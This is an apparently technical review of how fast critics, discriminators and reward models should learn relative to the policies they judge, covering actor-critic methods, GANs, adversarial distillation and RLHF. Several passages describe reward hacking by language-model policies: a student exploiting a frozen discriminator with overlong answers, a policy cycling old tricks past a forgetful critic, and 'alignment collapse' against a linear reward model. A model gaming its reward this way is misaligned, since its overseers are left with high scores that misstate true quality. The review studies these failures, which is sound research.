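Zheng and colleagues built Stackelberg actor-critic methods, in which the leader follows the total derivative and the follower takes ordinary gradient steps. The leader is the actor in some versions and the critic in others.

The cycling example described earlier, where an action θ earns a true reward of −θ²/5, also shows why a higher learning rate may not be enough to keep a critic up to date. With w for the critic's slope, the critic's loss is

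$$L = \big(w\theta + \tfrac{1}{5}\theta^2\big)^2$$

and its best response is w = −θ/5. The curvature of this loss in w is 2θ², so the critic learns more and more slowly as θ approaches zero. With equal learning rates and θ = 0.1, the critic closes the gap to its best response about ten times more slowly than an actor facing an up-to-date critic would approach zero. At θ = 0.01 it is about a thousand times slower. No fixed ratio of learning rates can make up for that all the way to the solution.

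The ordinary actor gradient is w. If θ starts positive, w becomes negative and θ falls, but near zero the critic hardly learns, so w stays negative and θ runs past zero. The critic corrects itself only once θ is far enough past zero, and then the same thing happens in reverse. The total derivative is −w − 0.6θ. With an outdated slope of w = −0.1, it moves the actor towards θ ≈ 0.17, where the critic can still learn, rather than through zero.

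Prakash, He and colleagues (2025) extended this example in *Bilevel Policy Optimization with Nyström Hypergradients* and found that training with ordinary gradients still cycled when the critic had a higher learning rate.

Zheng and colleagues then tested their methods on simulated control tasks in OpenAI Gym. In the basic actor-critic, they varied how many steps the critic took for each actor step. The version with a leading actor did best on every task when its critic took several steps. The actor's total derivative is calculated as if the critic will respond fully, and extra steps bring the critic closer to doing so. When the task was to balance a pole on a cart, the leading actor did better with one critic step than an ordinary actor did with 80.

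They also modified DDPG and SAC, two methods that learn from stored experience, including data from older policies. This makes the choice of leader less obvious, because the critic no longer simply evaluates the newest policy. In DDPG, a leading actor beat the ordinary method on every task, and a leading critic beat it on all but one, a simulated walking robot. In SAC, a leading actor did at least as well as the ordinary method, but the gains were smaller. A leading actor always outperformed a leading critic.

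Their explanation concerns the shape of each learner's objective. The critic minimises a squared error, so its loss is roughly bowl-shaped and has a clear minimum. The actor maximises the critic's prediction, which is closer to a linear function, and a linear function has no maximum. A critic that leads needs the inverse of the actor's Hessian, which is badly behaved when the actor's objective has almost no curvature. SAC fits this explanation because its bonus for acting randomly adds curvature to the actor's objective. With SAC, ordinary gradients already worked fairly well, and including the follower's response helped less.

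The comparison of leaders changed which learner used the total derivative and kept the networks and settings the same, so it is indirect evidence about speed. The tests with extra critic steps are more direct, and they favour a fast critic.

The critic's loss is quadratic in its predictions, but those predictions depend on the network's parameters in a complicated way, so the loss may not be bowl-shaped in the parameters. Zheng and colleagues used conjugate gradient to approximate the inverse of the critic's Hessian. Prakash and colleagues found that this occasionally produced very large errors because the Hessian could be nearly singular. Their method, BLPO, instead approximates the Hessian from a few randomly chosen columns (five in the experiments). Its critic takes 3 or 10 steps for each actor step, depending on the type of task, and has four times the actor's learning rate.

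Over 15 seeds, BLPO matched or beat PPO on all the control tasks they tested, and it learned much better policies on two walking and hopping robots. Removing parts of the method showed what mattered:

- **Extra critic steps without the total derivative** weren't enough to match BLPO on some tasks.
- **A higher critic learning rate without the extra steps** wasn't enough either.
- **The older approximation** sometimes made performance much worse, even with the extra steps.

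Prakash and colleagues also prove convergence for a linear critic. The learning rates in their proof scale as 1/κ for the critic and 1/κ³ for the actor, where κ is the largest curvature of the critic's loss divided by the smallest. An actor therefore has to slow down when its critic is hard to train. If κ is 10, the critic should be around 100 times as fast as the actor, ignoring constants. The factor of four that worked in practice is much smaller, so the proof is more useful for deciding which learner should be faster than for deciding by how much.

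### Why both results can be right

Critic-actor shows that the actor can be the follower, and the Stackelberg experiments show that it is often difficult to use in that role. Bhatnagar and colleagues' tabular actor had at most eight actions to choose from in each state, so it could easily find a near-best response to fixed values. Every value also kept receiving corrections. A neural-network actor choosing continuous movements would find a near-best response much harder to reach. If it trained to convergence against a slow critic, it would probably also find actions that the critic overrates, which is the same problem as overoptimisation against a reward model.

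With a table, the critic can represent every policy's value exactly, and both orders can approach the same optimal policy. With function approximation, the critic has to fit some states better than others, so the two orders may end at different policies. For this reason, Bhatnagar and colleagues treat their own results with function approximation as weaker evidence. On a 10,000-state grid, critic-actor did better than actor-critic with linear functions, but the two performed about equally with neural networks.

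### Pacing the critic in language-model training

In language-model training, the critic is usually called a value model. After each token (a word or piece of a word), it predicts the reward the finished response will receive. It therefore has to keep up with the policy even when the reward comes from a fixed rule, such as checking whether a maths answer is correct.

Developers often start the value model as a copy of a reward model. ByteDance's *VAPO* (2025) explains why this causes trouble. A reward model learns to score complete responses, so it tends to give low scores to unfinished ones. As a value model, it therefore underestimates the reward the policy will get from that point, and almost every next token looks like an improvement. These errors accumulate along the response, and with long chains of reasoning they can cause a policy trained with ordinary PPO to produce much shorter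 answers and get worse at the task.

*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) introduced value pretraining as a remedy for the collapse. A fixed policy generates responses, and the value model trains on the rewards they earn. Policy training begins once the value model's error is low enough. This is the extreme case of a fast critic, since the critic gets close to its best response before the actor changes at all. In the paper's ablations, value pretraining was crucial to preventing the collapse.

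A second change is to the critic's training targets. PPO commonly blends actual rewards with the critic's own later predictions, using a parameter λ. With λ = 0.95, a reward that arrives 100 tokens later has a weight of 0.95^100, or about 0.006, so early in a long response the critic learns almost entirely from its own predictions. A higher learning rate wouldn't solve this problem, because those targets contain almost no information about the reward. Both papers instead set λ = 1 for the critic, so that it learns from the full reward, and use a lower λ for the policy to reduce noise.

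With these changes and several others, *VAPO* raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on the AIME 2024 maths competition to 60, compared with 5 for ordinary PPO. That comparison combines seven techniques, so it doesn't isolate the effect of a better-paced critic. Pretraining also addresses only the start of a run, and refreshing a learned reward model later would change the value model's target again.

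Some methods avoid the pacing problem by having no critic. GRPO and DAPO sample several responses to the same prompt and compare each one's reward with the group's average. Because the average comes from the policy's own responses, it can't fall behind the policy, but every token in a response gets the same credit. *VAPO* beat DAPO's reported score by about 10 points on the same base model, which suggests that a critic can be worth keeping up to date.

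## What did adversarial training show about a judge that learns too fast or too slowly?

In a generative adversarial network (GAN), the model being scored drifts or oscillates if the judge falls behind, and may get no useful signal if the judge becomes nearly perfect. Later loss functions largely fixed the problem of the near-perfect judge, which made it reasonable to train the judge faster. Recent language-model systems use similar judges as rewards, and in the one direct test, a judge that kept learning worked far better than a frozen one.

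Goodfellow and colleagues introduced GANs in 2014. A generator turns random noise into an image, and a discriminator sees real and generated images and estimates the probability that each one is real. Padala and Gujar (2018), in *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)*, give the original objective, written here with θ for the generator and φ for the discriminator:

$$\min_\theta \max_\phi \;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \text{real}}\big[\log D_\phi(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log\big(1 - D_\phi(G_\theta(z))\big)\big]$$

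The generator plays the part of the policy and the discriminator that of the reward model, except that this game is zero-sum. For a fixed generator, the discriminator's best response is

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{real}}(x)}{p_{\text{real}}(x) + p_{\text{gen}}(x)}$$

An optimal discriminator gives a score of 0.75 to an image that is three times as likely to come from the real data as from the generator. The correct score changes whenever the generator does. The original convergence proof assumes that the discriminator reaches its best response at every step, but Padala and Gujar point out that this is impossible in finite time.

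### Separate learning rates

Heusel and colleagues proved that their two time-scale update rule, which gives the generator and discriminator separate learning rates, converges. They also argued that a slower generator should produce better images, because the discriminator has to learn a new pattern before the generator can pick it up. A generator that moves too fast keeps pushing the discriminator into new regions before the generator has learned what the discriminator had picked up in the old ones.

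Suppose the generator draws faces with misshapen ears. By the time the discriminator starts to penalize them, the generator is producing faces with good ears and blurred eyes. As the discriminator learns to detect blurred eyes, it gets worse at detecting misshapen ears, so they can come back.

To compare image quality, Heusel and colleagues introduced the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). They ran real and generated images through Inception-v3, an existing image classifier, and recorded the activations in one of its last layers. With m and C for the mean and covariance of those activations on generated images, and m_w and C_w for the same quantities on real images,

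$$\text{FID} = \|m - m_w\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(C + C_w - 2(C\,C_w)^{1/2}\big)$$

A lower score is better. With a single activation, the formula reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. A generator that repeats one average-looking face may therefore match the mean but still scores badly because its images vary too little.

They tested the rule on DCGAN, a standard convolutional GAN, and on WGAN-GP, which uses a different loss explained below. The best scores were:

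| Model and images | Discriminator rate | Generator rate | FID | Single rate for both | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN, CelebA faces | 0.00001 | 0.0005 | 12.5 | 0.0005 | 21.4 |
| DCGAN, CIFAR-10 objects | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 36.9 | 0.0001 | 37.7 |
| DCGAN, SVHN house numbers | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 12.5 | 0.00005 | 21.4 |
| DCGAN, LSUN bedrooms | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 57.5 | 0.00005 | 70.4 |
| WGAN-GP, CIFAR-10 | 0.0003 | 0.0001 | 24.8 | 0.0001 | 29.3 |
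| WGAN-GP, LSUN | 0.0003 | 0.0001 | 9.5 | 0.0001 | 20.5 |

Each setting had eight runs. DCGAN with a single learning rate for both networks improved faster at first, but every such run on CelebA and LSUN later diverged. The paper prints identical scores for CelebA and SVHN.

In all four DCGAN experiments, the *generator* had the larger learning rate, by a factor of between 5 and 50, so these results are weaker support for a fast discriminator than they appear. They don't contradict the theory, because, as the first section explained, a network with a larger rate doesn't necessarily learn faster. In one CelebA run with equal rates, for example, the discriminator's loss fell while the generator's rose.

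In the WGAN-GP experiments, the new version gave the discriminator a larger learning rate than the generator but trained it only once per generator update, while the original code trained it five times. Multiplying the discriminator's rate by its steps per generator update gives 0.0005 for the original and 0.0003 for the new version, with the same generator rate in both. In every row, the new version beat the original with a discriminator that was, by this crude measure, slower relative to the generator.

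Their toy problem shows how that can happen. One player lowers and the other raises

$$f(x,y) = (1+x^2)(100-y^2)$$

which has its solution at (0, 0). Near that point the gradient is about 200x in one direction and −2y in the other. With both rates at 0.01 the players diverged, and with both at 0.001 they converged slowly. The best result came from a rate of 0.0001 for x and 0.01 for y, which makes each player close about 2% of its remaining distance per step. The separate rates had in effect made the two speeds *equal*. Swapping the rates also led to convergence, but more slowly.

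The experiments are good evidence for tuning the two learning rates separately, but weak evidence about which network should learn faster. Searching over two rates also has a built-in advantage over searching over one shared rate, because it can still choose equal rates if those work best. Separate rates made no difference on BEGAN, a GAN that already balances the two networks' losses automatically.

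### When the judge becomes perfect

Training the discriminator to convergence before every generator step doesn't work with the original loss, even if a discriminator near its best response is good. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) explain why in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*.

A generator might turn 100 random numbers into a 64-by-64-pixel colour image, which has 12,288 values. Its possible images then form a thin surface of at most 100 dimensions in a 12,288-dimensional space. Real images also seem to lie on a thin surface. Two such surfaces overlap almost nowhere, much as two loose threads in a room touch at a few points at most. A discriminator can therefore separate real from generated images perfectly, even if the surfaces are very close and the generated images look good.

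The generator learns from the slope of the discriminator's output, which indicates how to change an image so that it looks more real. Arjovsky and Bottou prove that there is a perfect discriminator whose output is flat around almost every real and generated image. If the actual discriminator is within ε of that one, in both value and slope, the generator's gradient is tiny:

$$\Big\|\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_z\big[\log(1 - D(G_\theta(z)))\big]\Big\| < M\,\frac{\epsilon}{1-\epsilon}$$

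Here M measures how much the generator's images change when its parameters change. The bound is about 0.11M for ε = 0.1 and 0.001M for ε = 0.001.

They checked this by training a DCGAN for 1, 10 or 25 epochs, freezing the generator and training a new discriminator from scratch. The discriminator reached 100% accuracy, sometimes in under 50 steps, even when the generator had trained for 25 epochs and its images were remarkably good. *From GAN to WGAN (2019)* reproduces their gradient measurements, which show that the generator's gradient shrank by five orders of magnitude over 4,000 discriminator steps in the best case.

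In the terms of the earlier sections, the follower (the discriminator) meets all the theory's requirements, and the problem is the objective of the leader (the generator). With a fully trained discriminator, the generator minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which stays at its maximum of log 2 as long as the two surfaces barely overlap. The total derivative is then also zero, so accounting for the discriminator's response wouldn't help the generator.

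### Making a strong judge useful

The earliest remedy changed only the generator's loss, so that the generator maximises log D instead of minimising log(1 − D). If D = σ(s), where s is the discriminator's raw score, this changes the size of the loss's slope with respect to s from D to 1 − D. For a generated image that the discriminator rates at 0.001, the slope grows from 0.001 to 0.999.

But a loss that slopes steeply with the score doesn't help if the score itself is flat or erratic around the generated images. Arjovsky and Bottou report that updates still got worse as the discriminator improved, and that training became very unstable. *Stabilizing Generative Adversarial Networks (2019)* likewise describes the new loss as a partial fix that contributes to oscillation.

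Another remedy is to add noise to the real and generated images before they reach the discriminator, which spreads out the two distributions until they overlap. *A Chronological Survey of Theoretical Advancements in Generative Adversarial Networks (2023)* explains that even a well-trained discriminator then has a smooth, nonzero gradient.

The Wasserstein GAN, also from 2017, goes further and replaces the discriminator's task. Its judge, confusingly called a critic, doesn't predict future reward like the critics in the previous section. It gives each image an unbounded score and maximises the gap between the average scores of real and generated images, subject to a limit on how steeply the score can change:

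$$W = \max_{f \text{ with slope} \le 1} \;\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{gen}}[f(x)]$$

If all the real data sit at 0 on a line and all the generated data sit at a positive point θ, an ordinary discriminator can separate them perfectly whether θ is 5 or 0.01. The divergence is log 2 in both cases, so it gives the generator no direction to move in. The best critic, f(x) = −x, scores the real data higher than the generated data by θ, which gives the generator a slope of 1 towards the real data at any distance.

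Training a Wasserstein GAN's critic for longer improves the generator's gradient, because the critic's slope gets closer to the correct one. Wasserstein GANs therefore usually take several critic steps per generator step. The original WGAN-GP code used five for images and ten for text.

The limit on the slope is essential, since the critic could otherwise widen the gap forever by making its scores steeper. The first version kept every weight within a small range. WGAN-GP uses a gradient penalty instead, which it adds to the critic's loss at points between real and generated images:

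$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\|\nabla_x f(x)\| - 1\big)^2\Big]$$

This keeps the slope close to 1 and gives the fast learner a sensible best response to approach.

Unrolling changes the generator's update instead. The program simulates k further discriminator steps, computes the generator's gradient through them, and then discards the simulated discriminator. With k = 0 this is ordinary training, and as k grows it approximates the total derivative. A generator that keeps producing one convincing image scores well against the current discriminator but not against one that has had k steps to adapt, so unrolling protects against a generator that exploits a slow discriminator. Unrolling alone wouldn't fix the vanishing gradient, because under the original loss a fully adapted discriminator gives the generator almost no gradient.

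### Discriminators as rewards for language models

Text generators choose discrete tokens, so they can't use a discriminator's gradient to make small changes to a response. Recent systems instead use the discriminator's output as a reward to train the language model with reinforcement learning.

*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses adversarial training for distillation, in which a smaller student model learns from a stronger teacher. Its method, generative adversarial distillation (GAD), needs only the teacher's text. The teacher was GPT-5-Chat, and the students had between 3 and 14 billion parameters. The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an added scoring layer. It learns to score the teacher's response to each prompt above the student's, using the same Bradley–Terry loss as a reward model. The student trains with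 GRPO on its own responses.

Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, train models to reason using only expert answers, without an answer checker. In their method, RARO, a critic reads an expert's answer and the policy's answer to the same question, reasons about them, and either picks the one it takes to be the expert's or declares a tie. The policy earns a reward when the critic picks its answer. The same language model acts as both critic and policy.

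Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, modify GAD so that the discriminator also trains on older student responses. The three systems pace their judges as follows:

| System | Judge updates compared with policy updates | Warm-up | Frozen judge tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAD (Ye and colleagues) | one each per batch | one epoch for both, starting with 10 steps for the discriminator alone | yes |
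| GAD with older responses (Ma and colleagues) | one each per batch | one epoch for both | no |
| RARO (Cai and colleagues) | both in the same step; critic has 1/2 to 8/9 of the loss weight | none described | no |

None of them gives the judge several steps per policy step, as Wasserstein GANs do.

### A frozen judge against one that keeps learning

For the frozen version, Ye and colleagues first trained the student for one epoch on the teacher's responses. They then stopped updating the student, trained a discriminator on its output for two epochs, and used the frozen discriminator as the reward. After about 300 steps, the student was exploiting the discriminator with responses of up to 1,300 tokens, while the teacher's responses to the test prompts averaged 329 tokens.

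Training with the co-trained discriminator lasted about 2,400 steps, including the warm-up, with no reward hacking observed. Responses got longer there too, but only modestly. The 7-billion-parameter student averaged 414 tokens on the same prompts, up from 345 before distillation.

The frozen discriminator was well trained and presumably close to its best response when the student began to change, so its failure can be attributed fairly cleanly to not being updated. The result may overstate the danger for other reward models, though. A discriminator only has to find some difference between the teacher and one particular student. If that difference is length or detail, the student can easily overshoot the teacher. The training data for a reward model based on human preferences at least includes comparisons in which the longer answer lost.

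### Starting the two in balance

Ye and colleagues also removed each half of the warm-up. GPT-4o assigned the scores below, where 50 means parity with its own answers. The first column covers held-out prompts from the training source, and the second averages three other test sets.

| 7-billion-parameter student | Same source | Other sets |
|---|---|---|
| Full GAD | 50.8 | 50.0 |
| No student warm-up | 49.7 | 49.7 |
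| No discriminator warm-up | 49.0 | 47.7 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's text | 49.2 | 48.3 |

If the student isn't warmed up first, its responses are so unlike the teacher's that the discriminator, which acts as the judge, separates them easily and starts out too strong. Without its own warm-up, the discriminator starts out too weak to give informative feedback. Skipping the discriminator's warm-up hurt the student more, leaving it slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning alone. The differences are small and come from checkpoints selected for high GPT-4o scores, so the ranking is more convincing than the exact gaps.

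A larger discriminator didn't help either. Replacing a 3-billion-parameter discriminator with a 7-billion one lowered a 3-billion student's score from 48.9 to 47.8, and replacing a 7-billion discriminator with a 14-billion one lowered a 7-billion student's score from 50.8 to 50.5. Gao and colleagues had found that larger reward models were better when the reward model was fixed.

The vanishing gradient problem takes a different form in these systems. GAD's version of GRPO divides each response's difference from the group average by the group's standard deviation, so scores of 9.0 and 9.1 push the student as hard as scores of 0 and 10 would. A very confident discriminator still gives the student a training signal, but if its small score differences are mostly noise, the student learns from that noise as strongly as it would from real differences in quality.

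RARO's verdicts are closer to the original problem, because if the critic identified the expert every time, every policy answer would earn zero and the policy would have nothing to learn from. The tie option makes this less likely. In the maths experiments, the critic earned 1 for a correct pick and 0.55 for a tie, so a tie gave it a higher expected reward whenever it was less than 55% sure. The policy earned 0.6 for a tie. After about 150 steps, the critic declared a tie about 70% of the time. Removing the option lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on DeepMath, a set of maths problems, from 41.3% to 38.6%.

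### A judge that forgets

A judge that trains only on the newest responses can keep up with the policy and still lose its ability to judge earlier ones. Cai and colleagues guard against this by drawing half of the critic's comparisons from a store of all past policy answers. When they removed the store, the critic's reward began to swing severely after about 300 steps. The policy seemed to cycle through old tricks that the critic could no longer detect, until the critic declared every comparison a tie. Accuracy on DeepMath fell to 35.4%, about the same as ordinary fine-tuning on the expert answers. Heusel and colleagues described this danger for an overly fast generator, and here it appeared even though the critic had eight times the policy's loss weight.

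Ma and colleagues show what happens to the reward in this situation. For a discriminator trained to convergence, the ideal score is

$$r^*(x,y) = \log\frac{p_{\text{teacher}}(y|x)}{q(y|x)} + \text{constant}$$

where q is the distribution of the student responses that the discriminator trains on. Suppose the teacher writes answer A 80% of the time and B 20%, and the latest student has swung to 20% and 80%. Trained on the latest responses alone, the ideal discriminator scores A above B by log 16, or 2.77. If half of its data come from slightly older students that wrote each answer equally often, the gap is 2.01. The discriminator still prefers A, but a sudden swing by the student moves the scores less. In the toy case from the first section, this corresponds to lowering c, the sensitivity of the judge's target to the policy, without touching any learning rate.

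Their store holds only about the last 16 steps of responses and supplies half of each discriminator batch. The discriminator sees the same number of examples and takes the same number of steps as in ordinary GAD. Average scores rose by 1.0 to 2.0 points over ordinary GAD, depending on the student and on which of three models graded the answers. Scores rose in all 24 combinations of student, grader and test set, though these share prompts and aren't independent. In the same experiments, ordinary GAD beat plain fine-tuning by 0.1 to 2.4 points.

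They also approximated the lag by checking, before each update, how often the discriminator ranked the teacher's response above a fresh one from the current student. In one run of 748 updates, ordinary GAD averaged 89%, but its accuracy fell below 50% six times, which means that the student had moved to responses the discriminator ranked above the teacher's more often than not. When older responses were mixed in, this happened once. The comparison isn't exact, because each discriminator was ranking a different student's responses.

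In both systems, old responses helped as a supplement, and about half of the judge's data still came from the current policy. Training the judge mainly on old responses would bring back the stale-data problem from the earlier sections.

Replay didn't remove every instability. On poetry, where RARO's expert answers were published poems, the policy's and critic's rewards kept oscillating, although quality rose overall. Cai and colleagues also varied how the loss was weighted between the two roles on this task, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The validation score was 64.0 with 4/5 of the weight on the policy, 68.8 with 2/3 and 66.2 with 1/3. The heaviest policy weighting did worst, but the best setting still gave the policy more weight than the critic. Because the two roles share one set of parameters, the weights also change how much each role's training disturbs the other, so they can't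 be read simply as two learning speeds.

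## Is a language-model reward model more like a world model, a critic or a discriminator?

A reward model trained on human preferences is most like a world model, because the policy determines which responses people compare, but not which of two given responses they prefer. The main difference is that a world model for a robot gets the outcome of every action for free, while a reward model gets a label only when somebody pays a person to read the response.

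World models, critics and discriminators each taught a somewhat different lesson about speed, so it matters which of them a developer borrows from.

| | World model | Critic | Discriminator | Preference reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the right answer for a given output depend on the policy? | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does the training data depend on the policy? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
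| Does each new sample bring its own ground truth? | Yes, the next state | Partly, the rewards that followed | Yes, real or generated | No, a person has to judge it |
| Is the judge's loss opposed to the policy's objective? | No | No | Yes | No |

All four models train on what the policy produces, so all four can become outdated as it changes. They differ in whether their old data stays correct. A critic's old data can become wrong because the value of a chess position changes when the player improves. A discriminator's can too, because the correct score for an image depends on how often the current generator makes images like it. But a reward model's year-old comparison between two summaries is still correct if people's standards haven't changed.

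Models with the same loss function can be different kinds of judge. The discriminator in generative adversarial distillation uses the same Bradley–Terry loss as a preference reward model, but its labels depend on who wrote the text. If the student copies a teacher's response word for word, the teacher's copy is labeled the winner and the student's the loser. A person comparing the two copies without knowing who wrote them would treat them alike.

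For the same reason, GAN results about discriminators that learn too well apply less to reward models. A perfect discriminator can leave the generator without a useful gradient, because it only has to separate real samples from generated ones. Improving a preference reward model isn't dangerous in itself, because even a perfect one would still rank the policy's responses by quality.

Some of the answers in the table depend on the design. *Stackelberg Self-Annotation*, by Chu, Zhang and colleagues, sets a leading policy against the worst preference distribution within a fixed distance of the data. The judging side therefore opposes the policy, which makes it more like a discriminator. The "no" in the reward model's first row is also only approximate, because labellers may become stricter as responses improve, and a persuasive policy may fool them.

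### How far the world-model comparison goes

The three-part account of a policy's shortfall from model-based reinforcement learning carries over almost unchanged. Write R for a policy's average reward-model score and U for its average true utility. For the current policy π and the best policy π*,

$$U(\pi^*) - U(\pi) = \big[R(\pi^*) - R(\pi)\big] + \big[R(\pi) - U(\pi)\big] + \big[U(\pi^*) - R(\pi^*)\big]$$

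The three brackets measure, in order, imperfect policy training, overrating of the current policy and underrating of the best one. Adding a constant to every score raises the middle bracket and lowers the last one by the same amount, so the arbitrary level of Bradley–Terry scores cancels out.

The last bracket describes the same problem as the robot arm example. If the reward model wrongly gives low scores to short, blunt answers, the policy stops writing them, so people stop comparing them and the mistake persists.

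The comparison with a world model is less exact when it comes to compounding errors. A world model's errors compound as it predicts one state after another, whereas a reward model scores a finished response once. Lambert and Calandra note in *The Alignment Ceiling* that RLHF generally treats the whole response as a single action, which removes this source of error.

Researchers in model-based reinforcement learning already used the term "objective mismatch" for the gap between a world model that predicts accurately and one that leads to good control. Lambert and Calandra also describe the problem as harder in RLHF, which has three loosely connected parts instead of two: the reward model, the policy and the evaluation developers use to judge the result. RLHF also lacks an environment in the usual sense. A robotics team can run its policy for one episode and see how well it does, so it soon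 notices if the world model overestimated its performance, whereas a team training a chatbot needs new labels or a separate evaluation to notice such an error.

Optimistic errors therefore last longer in a reward model, because the correction has to wait for a labeller.

### Fast in computation or fast in information

A reward model can lag behind the policy because it hasn't finished learning from its labels, or because the labels don't contain what it needs to learn. If it retrains to convergence every hour on last month's comparisons, it learns quickly from its labels, but its information is still out of date.

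Developers of world models rarely have to separate these two speeds, because new experience arrives whenever the policy acts. One step of a robot arm also reveals the new position of every joint, while a comparison between two long essays yields at most one bit. That bit isn't very reliable either. Lambert and Calandra report that reward models typically agree with held-out human choices only 60–75% of the time.

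The toy case from the first section can show what limits a reward model when computation is free. Its single parameter should equal cθ, where c is the sensitivity of the target to the policy, and the policy moves by δ per step. Suppose that m labels arrive per policy step, each measuring the current target with a random error of standard deviation s, and that the reward model instantly fits the average of the latest W labels. Those labels are on average about W/(2m) steps old, so the expected squared error is

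$$\left(\frac{c\,\delta\, W}{2m}\right)^2 + \frac{s^2}{W}$$

The first term comes from stale labels and the second from noisy ones. Keeping more labels averages out the noise but makes the data older. The best compromise is

$$W^* = \left(\frac{2 s^2 m^2}{c^2\delta^2}\right)^{1/3}$$

With c = s = 1, δ = 0.01 and one label per policy step, the reward model should keep about 27 labels, and its typical error is 0.24. With eight labels per step, it should keep about 109, and the error halves to 0.12. Slowing the policy to an eighth of its speed while still collecting one label per step gives the same improvement.

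The error depends on δ and m only through δ/m, the distance the policy moves per label, and the reward model's learning rate doesn't appear in the result. A developer who can't afford more labels can therefore slow the policy instead, although halving the error takes eight times as many labels for the same policy movement. The exact exponent comes from the toy assumptions, but the dependence on labels per unit of movement is probably more general.

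If the reward model can represent people's preferences exactly and its data cover the relevant responses, c is zero. Old labels then never become misleading, and the reward model can keep all of them. So a reward model's capacity affects how fast it needs to learn.

Labels from another AI model are much cheaper than human labels and arrive much faster. They make the reward model behave more like a world model whose environment is free to sample, except that the labelling model's judgement takes the place of the environment. A reward model that updates faster will therefore also learn the labelling model's mistakes sooner.

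### Two camps, two problems

Theorists disagree about whether the policy or the reward model leads in RLHF, but their disagreement is mostly not about speed.

STA-RLHF, a 2024 method by Makar-Limanov and colleagues, makes the policy the leader. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as a nested optimisation that searches for a Stackelberg equilibrium. Gauthier and colleagues also make the policy the leader, because it generates the data that the reward model then fits. They say STA-RLHF uses heuristic nested gradients and doesn't work out how the policy steers the reward model, which their own work does.

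Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *PARL*, make the reward model the leader. They object that the usual training loop fits the reward model to a dataset as if that dataset were fixed, although it came from a policy that the reward model itself had shaped. Their general problem is to choose reward parameters φ by evaluating the policy that results from them:

$$\max_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_{\theta^*(\phi)}}\big[E_\phi(\tau)\big] + Z(\phi)$$

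Here τ is a stretch of the trained policy's behaviour, E_φ is the designer's evaluation of that behaviour, and Z is a penalty or prior on the reward parameters. The evaluation can be any alignment objective, such as human preferences or social welfare, and doesn't have to measure the reward model's predictive accuracy.

For RLHF, however, *PARL* sets E_φ to the log-likelihood of people's choices, which is the negative of the reward model's prediction loss L, measured on the best-responding policy's data. This gives the leading reward model from the section on the total derivative, with the same side effect. The reward model could reduce its loss by steering the policy towards erratic quality, which makes the comparisons easier to predict. When two responses are equally good, people are equally likely to choose either, so even a perfect reward model has a loss of 0.69. When people prefer one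 response 95% of the time, the lowest possible loss is 0.20. An independent evaluation of the policy would avoid this side effect.

*PARL*'s experiments evidently worked despite the side effect. Chakraborty and colleagues trained simulated robots to walk, open a door and press a button, using programs that made some human-like mistakes in place of human teachers. Their algorithm takes K policy steps for each reward-model step and includes the policy's response in the reward model's gradient. It needed up to 63% fewer samples than earlier methods. But they didn't test a version in which the policy leads, and the algorithm takes K steps because the gradient formula requires the policy's best response. The result therefore supports accounting for the policy's response, but it doesn't show that the reward model should move more slowly.

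The reward-side camp sometimes wants a reward model that is deliberately inaccurate. *Reward Shaping for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) starts from the fact that the KL penalty can preserve a bias in the base policy, even if the reward model has learned users' preferences. Suppose that users prefer answer A to answer B by 1 unit of utility, but the base policy writes A only 10% of the time. With β = 1, the optimal policy under accurate scores writes A 23% of the time:

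$$\frac{0.1\,e^{1}}{0.1\,e^{1} + 0.9} \approx 0.23$$

Exaggerating the gap to 4 units raises this to 86%. A designer who cares about the final policy may therefore prefer the exaggerated scores, though according to the paper, amplifying rewards increases the risk of reward hacking.

The problem is to find a policy that scores well after the reward model has been refitted to it when the policy leads, and to find scores that produce a good policy when the reward model leads. These problems can have different solutions even if the reward model can represent people's preferences perfectly, as the example of answers A and B shows. An ordinary reward model that retrains to predict labels is closer to the case where the policy leads, and I expect the same is true of most RLHF systems that refresh their reward model.

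### Alignment collapse

Retraining the reward model doesn't necessarily stop the policy from exploiting it. Even if each update corrects the latest error, the policy may already be exploiting another. Gauthier and colleagues use the term *alignment collapse* for a cycle in which the policy moves towards responses that the reward model overrates, the reward model retrains on them, and the policy ends up with high scores and low true utility. They trace the cycle to the missing term in the policy's gradient.

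Speeding up the reward model would seem to be the obvious cure. A one-number version of their simplest simulation shows why it may not be. Let the true utility of an action a be a sharp peak around 3:

$$U(a) = 10\,e^{-0.3(a-3)^2}$$

The reward model is restricted to a straight line through zero, so it scores an action a as wa. It retrains instantly on the current action's true utility, U(a), so w = U(a)/a. At each step, the policy maximises wa − 0.1a², treating w as fixed.

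When the policy reaches the ideal action, a = 3, the line has a slope of 3.33. The penalty offsets only 0.6 of that, so the policy keeps increasing a. It stops at about 4.67, where true utility is 4.35 instead of 10. Throughout, the reward model's score for the current action is exactly right. Its error is in the slope, which implies that larger actions would be better still, and retraining cannot fix that as long as the model is a straight line.

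Either of two other changes would fix this. A reward model flexible enough to represent the peak would have a slope of zero at a = 3, and the policy would stop at 2.90, just short of the ideal because of the penalty. A policy that followed the total derivative would also stop at 2.90, even with a straight-line reward model, because the refitted score always equals the true utility.

Gauthier and colleagues' simulation had 50 dimensions, of which only 3 affected true utility. The ordinary policy increasingly moved along the other 47. For an idealised version, they prove that the policy never leaves the line set by the reward model's initial weights and settles beyond the best point on that line. Because the reward model trains only on actions along the line, training never corrects the error in the line's direction.

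### What the experiments say about speed

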